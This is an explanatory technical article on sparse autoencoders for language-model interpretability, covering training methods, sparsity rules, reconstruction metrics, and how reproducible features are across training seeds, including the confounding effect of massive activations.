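# Sparse autoencoder features across layers and fine-tuning checkpoints in language models

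## What does a sparse autoencoder extract, and how is it trained?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one as a sum of a few parts drawn from a large learned collection. The collection is called the SAE's dictionary, and each part is a feature (many papers say "latent"). Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Training optimises the SAE to approximate the model's internal state using only a few features at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page compares a feature to a detector that lights up when the model recognises a concept. Researchers hope features will work this way, but training does not directly optimise for it.

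A dictionary is normally specific to one layer of one version of one model. Many interesting questions, however, involve comparing layers or versions, such as whether a feature in an early layer persists into later ones, or whether a feature existed before further training. Answering these questions requires distinguishing changes in the model from accidents of dictionary training.

### Activations, layers and checkpoints

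A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. Almost all of today's models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For every token the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds to it twice: first through attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and then through a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as

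$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Since layers only add, the stream at layer 10 is the token's starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to 10 wrote. A later layer can still cancel an earlier contribution by adding its negative.

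An activation is the vector for one token at one point in the network. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model often used in this research, a residual-stream activation has 768 numbers.

Developers save versions of a model as training proceeds, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces the base model. Further training on a narrower task or style produces a fine-tuned model, or a chat model if the aim is conversation. Gemma 3 is a convenient example because Google DeepMind publishes dictionaries for both the pre-trained ("pt") and instruction-tuned ("it") versions at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

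### Superposition

Reading an activation number by number mostly fails because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, meaning the model represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

A space with 768 dimensions can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network that stores concepts as directions can therefore fit in extra ones if some overlap. This overlap causes interference, since a reading along one direction picks up a little of every other active direction that overlaps with it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points out that the benefit of storing extra concepts outweighs the interference only when each feature is rarely active.

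Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), where small networks arranged their features into triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. They wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks, and it is still somewhat unclear. Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They note that neurons can respond to unrelated things even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, and that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. So an SAE that finds interpretable features is weak evidence that the network uses superposition.

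### Encoder, decoder and loss

If each activation is a sparse sum of directions from a large set, we can try to find that set. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers worked on this problem, called sparse coding, in the 1990s. Their methods usually ran a separate search for each data point, which is too slow for billions of activations. An SAE replaces the search with an encoder that computes how much of each direction an activation contains in one step.

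Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers, and let the dictionary have $m$ features, with $m$ larger than $d$. The encoder and decoder are

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a list of $m$ feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative and small values to zero. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what training adjusts, so as to minimise

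$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The penalty $S(f)$ grows as more features become active, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is feature $i$'s decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active. People often treat this direction as the feature itself. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead treat a feature as a pair, with encoder weights that determine when it is active and a decoder direction that determines what it contributes. The encoder weights and decoder direction need not point the same way, although Cunningham and colleagues made them do so by using one matrix for both. To ablate a feature, researchers subtract its activation times its decoder direction from the residual stream and observe how the output changes.

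A two-dimensional example shows the main difficulty. Take a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1, and the activation (1.2, 1.6). One feature rebuilds it exactly:

2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6)

Now delete the third direction. The reconstruction is still exact, but it takes two features:

1.2 × (1, 0) + 1.6 × (0, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)

The activation is the same in both cases, yet one dictionary yields a single feature at strength 2 and the other yields two different features at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. If someone trains one dictionary on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, and only the second happens to include (0.6, 0.8), a new feature will seem to have appeared even though the model's activation may be unchanged. Reconstruction error can't settle which decomposition is right, because it is zero for both. The one-feature version is sparser,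 but the training method rewards sparsity, and the model may not work that way. The example illustrates why Barez and colleagues recommend describing SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

### Measures of quality

Papers on SAEs report three numbers again and again. L0 is the average number of active features per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

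$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than always predicting the average activation. Some papers report explained variance instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

FVU treats all errors of the same size alike, including errors that would have no effect on the model's later layers. The third measure is how much the errors worsen the model's next-token predictions. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the activation with its reconstruction, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the increase in cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of prediction error.

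This increase can look small or large depending on how it is reported. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Measured against the very bad baseline of setting the activation to zero, the dictionary preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But when its reconstruction replaced the activation, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pre-training compute. The second figure seems more informative.

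None of these numbers measures whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token could score perfectly by giving every possible activation its own direction, but its features would not help anyone understand the model.

### Four ways to keep the active features few

The earliest language-model SAEs used ReLU, a function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, together with an L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations. They used this sum instead of a count of active features, the more natural measure, because the sum has a slope that gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights in small downhill steps) can follow. A count changes in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. In the example above, the L1 sum is also lower for the sparser answer, at 2 for the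 single feature against 2.8 for the pair.

The L1 penalty also grows with the size of feature activations, so training makes every active feature a bit too weak, an effect called shrinkage. If only (0.6, 0.8) is active, at strength $f$, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the feature settles at 1.9, although 2 would reconstruct the input exactly. Halving all feature activations and doubling the decoder directions would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1.

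TopK drops the sparsity penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. Gao and colleagues checked for shrinkage by freezing the choice of active features and re-optimising their strengths. The strengths rose on average in ReLU dictionaries, as expected if the penalty had pushed them down, but not in TopK dictionaries.

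TopK's weakness is that it gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to represent. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens. Tokens still use $k$ features on average, but individual tokens in the paper's tests used anywhere from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of a text, which carries little information. After training there is no batch to select from, so the SAE keeps values above a fixed threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept during training. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for all of its SAEs.

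JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. In the earlier example, if the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, the values before $\sigma$ are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Plain ReLU keeps all three, and the reconstruction is twice as long as it should be. Lowering every value by 1.6 before applying ReLU leaves only the right feature, but at strength 0.4. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.8 leaves that feature at its full strength of 2. The threshold is hard to learn because of the same missing slope as before. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated the slope of the average loss from tokens whose values fall close to the threshold, which let them penalise L0 directly. Their dictionaries had a few features active on more than 10% of tokens, and these tended to be harder to interpret. Gemma Scope 2,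 the set of dictionaries for Gemma 3, uses JumpReLU with a quadratic L0 penalty and another penalty that prevents such frequent features, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained all four kinds on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each. The rows below show only the results at similar L0, with explained variance converted to FVU.

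| Rule | What stays active | Effect on strengths | L0 | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | every value above zero | shrinks them | 62 | 0.167 |
| TopK | the k largest per token | none | 64 | 0.108 |
| BatchTopK | the n × k largest per batch | none | 64 | 0.108 |
| JumpReLU | values above a learned threshold | none | 58 | 0.116 |

ReLU with L1 leaves about 50% more unexplained than TopK does. The other three are close, and their ranking isn't settled. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat TopK on GPT-2, but the two perform equally well here. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, they found that BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every sparsity they tried, but degraded the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest setting. Barez and colleagues add that gains on such measures do not reliably make a dictionary more useful for later tasks.

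### A training run

Gerasimov and colleagues used a fairly typical training procedure. They ran GPT-2 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and recorded residual-stream activations at one layer, keeping about 262,000 in a buffer at a time. At each training step, they drew 8,192 activations at random from the buffer, encoded and decoded them with the autoencoder, measured the loss, and adjusted the autoencoder's weights. At that batch size, one pass through one billion activations takes roughly 122,000 steps.

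Researchers normalise activations before training an SAE because the effect of a given $\lambda$ or threshold depends on the length of the vectors. Gao and colleagues subtracted each vector's mean and rescaled it to length 1, and thought that a main effect was to give the first tokens of a text less weight. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled the dataset as a whole, and report that the same default settings then worked quite reliably at other layers and in other models, which helps when training a separate SAE for each layer. Gerasimov and colleagues folded their normalisation into the SAE's weights at the end, so that the finished SAE accepts raw activations.

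Training also requires choosing the width (how many features) and the sparsity. For TopK, Barez and colleagues report common values of $k$ between 32 and 150. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* model card lists widths from about 16,000 to a million and generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000. A wider dictionary reconstructs better but needs more data. In Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 runs, the number of tokens until convergence grew as roughly the 0.6th power of the width, so ten times the features took about four times the tokens.

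Dictionary width also affects which features are learned. In a wider dictionary, a single "bank" feature may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. Sparsity pressure can also cause absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate "short" feature has absorbed the "starts with S" direction. A reader who looks only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the word's first letter.

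Some features stop activating altogether, which wastes capacity. Poor initial weights or too much sparsity pressure early in training can cause this. In Gao and colleagues' tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. The two most effective countermeasures were initializing each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both, only 7% of features were dead in the 16-million-feature dictionary. Percentages from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define dead features differently. Gao and colleagues counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, while Gerasimov and colleagues, when deciding which features to revive, used a threshold of 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens.

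### Comparing two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one has no relation to feature 12 in another. Even two runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, produce different dictionaries, so any comparison between dictionaries has to start by matching their features.

The usual measure is the cosine similarity of two decoder directions $u$ and $v$:

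$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A common rule counts two features as matched when their cosine is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. This is far above chance in 768 dimensions, where even the closest of 16,384 random directions would usually reach only about 0.15. The exact cutoff is a convention. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, fewer features matched in every type of SAE, but the ranking of the types stayed the same.

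There are two ways to pair features between dictionaries A and B. Best match pairs each feature in A with the most similar feature in B, so several features in A may share a partner. One-to-one assignment, which the Hungarian algorithm computes, allows each feature only one partner and maximises the total similarity. Suppose A contains (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and B contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). Under best match, both features in A pair with (0, 1) in B, at cosines of 1 and 0.8, and both count as matches. Under one-to-one assignment, (0.6, 0.8) pairs with (1, 0) instead, at a cosine of 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the match rate drops from 100% to 50%.

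The gap is much smaller in real dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two rules gave nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (the number of features matched under both rules divided by the number matched under either). Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), found that average similarity was only slightly higher under best match. Both results are for dictionaries of equal size trained on the same activations. They may not hold for dictionaries of different widths, where several narrow features may be closest to the same broad one.

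*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter matching rule. It runs the one-to-one assignment separately on encoder and decoder weights, and accepts a pair of features only if both assignments agree and both cosine similarities pass the threshold. This guards against matching two features that contribute the same direction but activate under different conditions.

All of these rules assume that the two sets of directions are in the same space. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 numbers and those of Pythia-410M, another research model, have 1,024, so the cosine between their features is undefined. Even when the lengths match, a direction may not mean the same thing at two distant layers. Matching by activation correlation avoids this assumption. This method runs both models on the same text, records each feature's activation on every token, and pairs the features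 whose activations rise and fall together. It needs data, whereas cosine needs only the weights, and it is noisy for rare features, which may be active on only a handful of tokens in the sample. It can also pair two features that respond to the same text but push the model's output in different directions. Crosscoders, a later variant of sparse autoencoders, avoid matching by training one dictionary on several layers or models at once.

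## Would a second training run find the same features?

In published results, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed share anywhere from under 2% to more than 80% of their features, depending on the type of SAE, its size, the amount of training data and how strictly the researchers matched features. Dictionaries trained on two checkpoints would therefore differ somewhat even if the model had not changed.

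### Two seeds on the same data

In tests by Paulo and Belrose, reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a second training run found only some of the same features. They trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, a small research model. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. The SAEs shared only 42% of their features, counting a match only when the encoder and decoder agreed on it. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30%. If a model used one fixed list of features, and SAEs found that list, two training runs would give the same dictionary apart from the order of its entries.

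These two figures don't establish that larger models have less reproducible features, because the Llama dictionaries were also larger. Within Pythia-160M, the overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of features.

They then trained seven more SAEs on the Pythia data, for a total of nine. About 35% of the features in any one SAE still had no counterpart in the other eight. This share fell slowly with each added SAE, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero.

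Some of the unmatched features, or "orphans", were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given this description predicted where the feature was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Yet the feature's assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters embedded in longer words. Features found in more runs scored better on average, but a feature with a clear description may still not appear in another run.

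On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty shared many more features across training runs than TopK SAEs did, even at equal sparsity. Earlier studies of GPT-2 reported overlaps above 90%, probably because they used ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

### Stable and unstable features

A comparison of two runs gives only a yes or no for each feature. To get a probability, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 64 active features per token. They picked one as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95, with the usual cosine threshold of 0.7:

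$$\hat p_i = \frac{\text{number of other dictionaries with a match for feature } i}{95}$$

The mean of this reappearance probability was about 0.75, but few features had a probability close to that. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller, separate group recurred in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95 (91 or more matches out of 95) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (four or fewer). In their GPT-2 experiments at this layer and dictionary size, about half of the features were stable and 8 to 10% were unstable.

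The mean of 0.75 isn't comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder weights, which makes matching easier, and they used the residual stream instead of an MLP's output.

According to descriptions written by a language model, unstable features mostly track spelling, such as words that start with "Tor" or contain "wr", while stable features more often track phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to", "no longer" or reflexive pronouns. Among the descriptions that predicted feature activity reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 was given 100 labelled descriptions, without being told what the labels meant, and then sorted another 100 with 88% accuracy.

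Unstable features also matter less to the model, at least on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of features from the reconstruction, taking out four unstable features for every stable one. This ratio more than makes up for stable features being active about 2.4 times as often (on 0.44% of tokens against 0.18%). Removing the unstable features barely lowered explained variance and only modestly worsened next-token predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage.

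As a control, SAEs were also trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost none of their features fell in the stable group. Automatic descriptions of these features could still score well, so the scores alone would not have shown that the model had learned nothing.

### Missing features or different bases?

An unmatched feature has two possible explanations. The second run may have failed to learn something that the first one learned, in which case each dictionary is an incomplete sample and further runs would find the missing features. Or both runs may have covered the same part of activation space but divided it along different directions, like two bases for the same subspace.

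A small example shows how completely matching can fail in the second case. Suppose run A learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while run B learns

(−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 2/3, −1/3).

Each set consists of three perpendicular unit vectors that span three-dimensional space. But every cosine between a vector in A and one in B is either 2/3 or −1/3, so no pair reaches 0.7 and the match rate is zero.

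Gerasimov and colleagues found something like this with unstable features. They estimated that the decoder directions of unstable features effectively occupy roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while those of equally large sets of stable features occupy about 620. They also found that the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for nearly as much of another run's unstable features as that run's own main directions did.

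Some of this agreement is expected by chance. A random 450-dimensional subspace captures, on average, 59% of the squared length of any vector in a 768-dimensional space. Agreement on a few leading directions is therefore better evidence than agreement on the whole subspace.

For a cleaner test, Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset from 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly in every run, but the features in the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The 20 crowded features were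 real, so an SAE can find the right subspace and still miss the features in it.

The evidence that dictionaries miss features comes partly from the interpretable orphans and partly from larger dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes using a method called SAE stitching. The method divides a larger dictionary's features into novel features, which the smaller dictionary lacks, and reconstruction features, which resemble ones the smaller dictionary already has. The novel features show that the smaller dictionary leaves some things out, rather than only describing them more coarsely.

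The same work also has evidence against treating any dictionary as a list of basic units. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first, and it split them into smaller interpretable parts. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several widths for a given task. They remain uncertain whether a canonical set of features exists.

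Each reading is probably right for some features. The different-bases reading has better support for the unstable group. The missing-features reading seems more natural for features that recur in, say, half of all runs, since a dictionary of limited size might include some rare features in one run and others in the next. That middle group has been studied less because Gerasimov and colleagues concentrated on the two extremes.

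### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the features at the very top of the ranking, those a model depends on most, are less reproducible than others, although the masking test might suggest the reverse.

They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, using 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text and, for most models, five seeds. They defined a feature's importance as the increase in the model's prediction loss when they set that feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Four other models gave similar results. But 60% of GPT-2's 300 most important features recurred, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary, so the problem is concentrated among the few most important features. Across all features,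 importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation in every model. These findings are compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' result, because random sets of features would contain few of the important features that don't recur.

The cause is that language models produce a handful of activation values far larger than all the others on a few tokens, often the first in a text. Early MLPs write these massive activations, which help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention largely regardless of the text's content. Variance depends on squared distances from the mean, so these tokens dominate it. In GPT-2's layer 6 they make up about 1.4% of tokens, yet the direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component (PC1), accounts for 97% of the variance across all tokens. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position of each text and recomputed PC1, its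 share of the variance in GPT-2 dropped to about 4%.

An SAE has to reconstruct this enormous component, and there are infinitely many ways to do so. Write the component as $a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction and $a$ its strength. A single feature pointing along $v$ would do. But so would two features that lean away from $v$ on opposite sides:

$$a v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u) + \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}(\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u)$$

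Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, and $\theta$ is the angle between each of the two features and $v$. The $u$ parts cancel, leaving $a v$. If one run uses $u$ and another uses a direction $u'$ perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, the cosine between their features is $\cos^2\theta$. At an angle of 60 degrees that is 0.25, far below the threshold for a match. TopK limits only how many features are active, so both solutions give zero error and fit easily within a budget of 64.

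The cancellation also explains why these features look so important. At 60 degrees, each of the two has strength $a$. Deleting one removes half of the PC1 component and leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which is very large because $a$ is. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 features, leaving the reconstruction of PC1 untouched, they reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage in four models. Most of the damage from ablation therefore came from disrupting a cancellation that the SAE itself had created.

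Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Four of the ten dictionaries had a single feature pointing almost straight along PC1, and Gemma 2 2B's had two. Such features recurred every time. PC1 holds a smaller part of the variance in the two Gemma 2 models (78% and 70%), where 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred.

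### What high explained variance can hide

The same direction inflates the usual measure of reconstruction quality. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the total variance. The reconstruction error splits into a part along PC1 and a part outside it, which Delisle and Tan call content:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dropping it gives

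$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

For GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.97 and the SAE explains 99.6% of the variance, so the total FVU is 0.004. Dividing this by $1 - w_1 = 0.03$ gives about 0.13. The SAE therefore misses only 0.4% of the total variance but roughly 13% of the variance outside one direction. Direct measurement gave 14.1%, and the difference comes from rounding the inputs.

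The table gives results for five of the models. Removal means training the SAE on activations without their PC1 component.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU | Top 50 that recur, before and after removal | Whole dictionary, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 5.5%, 73.0% | 46.6%, 44.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 6.0%, 92.0% | 62.9%, 58.7% |
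| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 39.5%, 94.5% | 66.2%, 68.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.330 | 6.0%, 99.5% | 47.8%, 61.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 92.0%, 94.5% | 58.1%, 60.6% |

Qwen is the extreme case. Its SAE explains 99.96% of the variance and leaves a third of the content unexplained.

How much this affects published dictionaries depends on how their makers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically about 2.1 times total FVU in the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries they tested, which were for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The typical ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. The GPT-2 dictionaries rescale each activation before encoding it, which removes most of the imbalance.

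### Taking out the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan recommend a simple repair called PC1 bypass. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the model. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The bypass also improved reconstruction. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features for PC1 in the three models where this was counted, and the bypass frees these features for other uses. Content FVU fell by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models. The damage from replacing activations with reconstructions fell by up to 44%.

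Someone with an existing dictionary doesn't need to retrain it. Filtering out every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 removes 0.7 to 3.9% of live features, and 77.5 to 96% of the 50 most important remaining features recur. These features are also somewhat more useful. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. The filtered ranking raised the success rate to only 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2%, respectively.

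A second experiment tested this explanation. If TopK permits tiles because it doesn't penalize large activations, adding an L1 penalty should discourage them. In the 60-degree example, the activations sum to $a$ for the single aligned feature and $2a$ for the pair, so the penalty favors the single feature. Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2. At the highest strength they tested in that experiment, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%.

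The penalty's effect did not quite match the simple account. The number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per dictionary, and 72% of them now recurred. So the runs still split PC1 among many features, but mostly in the same way. The penalty's strength also must be chosen carefully. In another GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of the training updates, the same strength left only about 53 live features and a dictionary that explained almost nothing outside PC1.

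SAEs trained with ReLU and L1 from the start shared 95 to 100% of their top 50 features across runs in every model tested. This fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that L1 training depends less on the seed.

With or without bypass, between 44 and 68% of all live TopK features recur across runs, so whole dictionaries are still not reproducible. Massive activations explain the strange behaviour of the top-ranked features but very little of the ordinary disagreement between runs.

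### Sparsity, width and training data

Allowing more active features per token improves reconstruction but makes features less reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised this number, $k$, from 32 to 80 on GPT-2, the FVU fell from 0.138 to 0.098, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50% and the share of unstable ones rose from 5% to 12%. They suggest that a lower $k$ leaves fewer equally good ways to divide up an activation. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a steeper drop at higher values. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$, and almost none at $k = 256$, where adding data made little difference.

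The effect of width is less clear. Overlap fell with width in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but Gerasimov and colleagues found no uniform trend. Increasing the number of features from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the unstable share slightly at layer 7 of GPT-2, from 8% to 5%, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. The matching rules may account for part of the disagreement, since each feature has more candidates in a wider dictionary under a best-match rule.

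More training data improves reproducibility for much longer than it improves reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 1, 5 and 10% of a stream of 500 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on the full stream. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 1% reconstructed activations nearly as well as the full-data SAE, but its features did not match as closely. Under the strict matching rule, the share of features with a match in the full-data dictionary was as follows.

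| Activations used | BatchTopK, 16,000 features | ReLU, 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 5 million activations, matching by encoder and matching by decoder already gave the same counterpart for two thirds of the features in the BatchTopK dictionary, though the matched features were seldom very similar. Features matched this way can respond to unrelated content. In one ReLU example with moderate similarity, the small-data feature responded to medical terms, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

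These figures may overstate the overlap. In two of the three ReLU example pairs in the paper, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. With different seeds, the overlap could well be lower.

More data alone is unlikely to remove the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share levelled off at about 8%, although the stable share kept growing slowly. A theorem by Ghosh and colleagues helps explain why. It proves that a dictionary trained on a random fraction of the data approaches the full-data one as the dataset grows, but only if training gets close to the best solution and all the best solutions contain the same features. More data reduces sampling noise, but it can't make one of two equally good dictionaries better than the other, and the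 many ways of splitting PC1 are equally good.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

The easiest remedy is to go back to ReLU with L1. At similar sparsity on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that 81% of its features were stable and only 0.3% unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK, but its reconstruction was worse. JumpReLU avoids most of that decline in reconstruction, with 62% of its features stable and 3% unstable. Changing the loss to give more weight to low-variance directions also reduced instability, but it substantially reduced explained variance.

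Pooling several runs avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues gathered the features of several independently trained SAEs, dropped near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After only about 2 million tokens of further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. A dictionary built from the features that recurred least often did worse than one started from random weights. On standard benchmarks, the pooled dictionary had slightly better automatic descriptions (0.850 against 0.818) and did slightly worse on two tests that involve removing features. During the further training, some features drifted towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that unstable directions contribute something to reconstruction. The drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one, although a handful is enough to gain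 much of the benefit.

Another method, which needs less compute, is to penalise large weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M and compared three seeds. The share of live features that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35%.

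That gain is smaller than it seems, because the penalty killed about 90% of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 features at $k = 40$. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600 features, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of reproducible features may have no more than doubled. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size. They did not train an unpenalised SAE of about 1,500 features, which would be the natural check.

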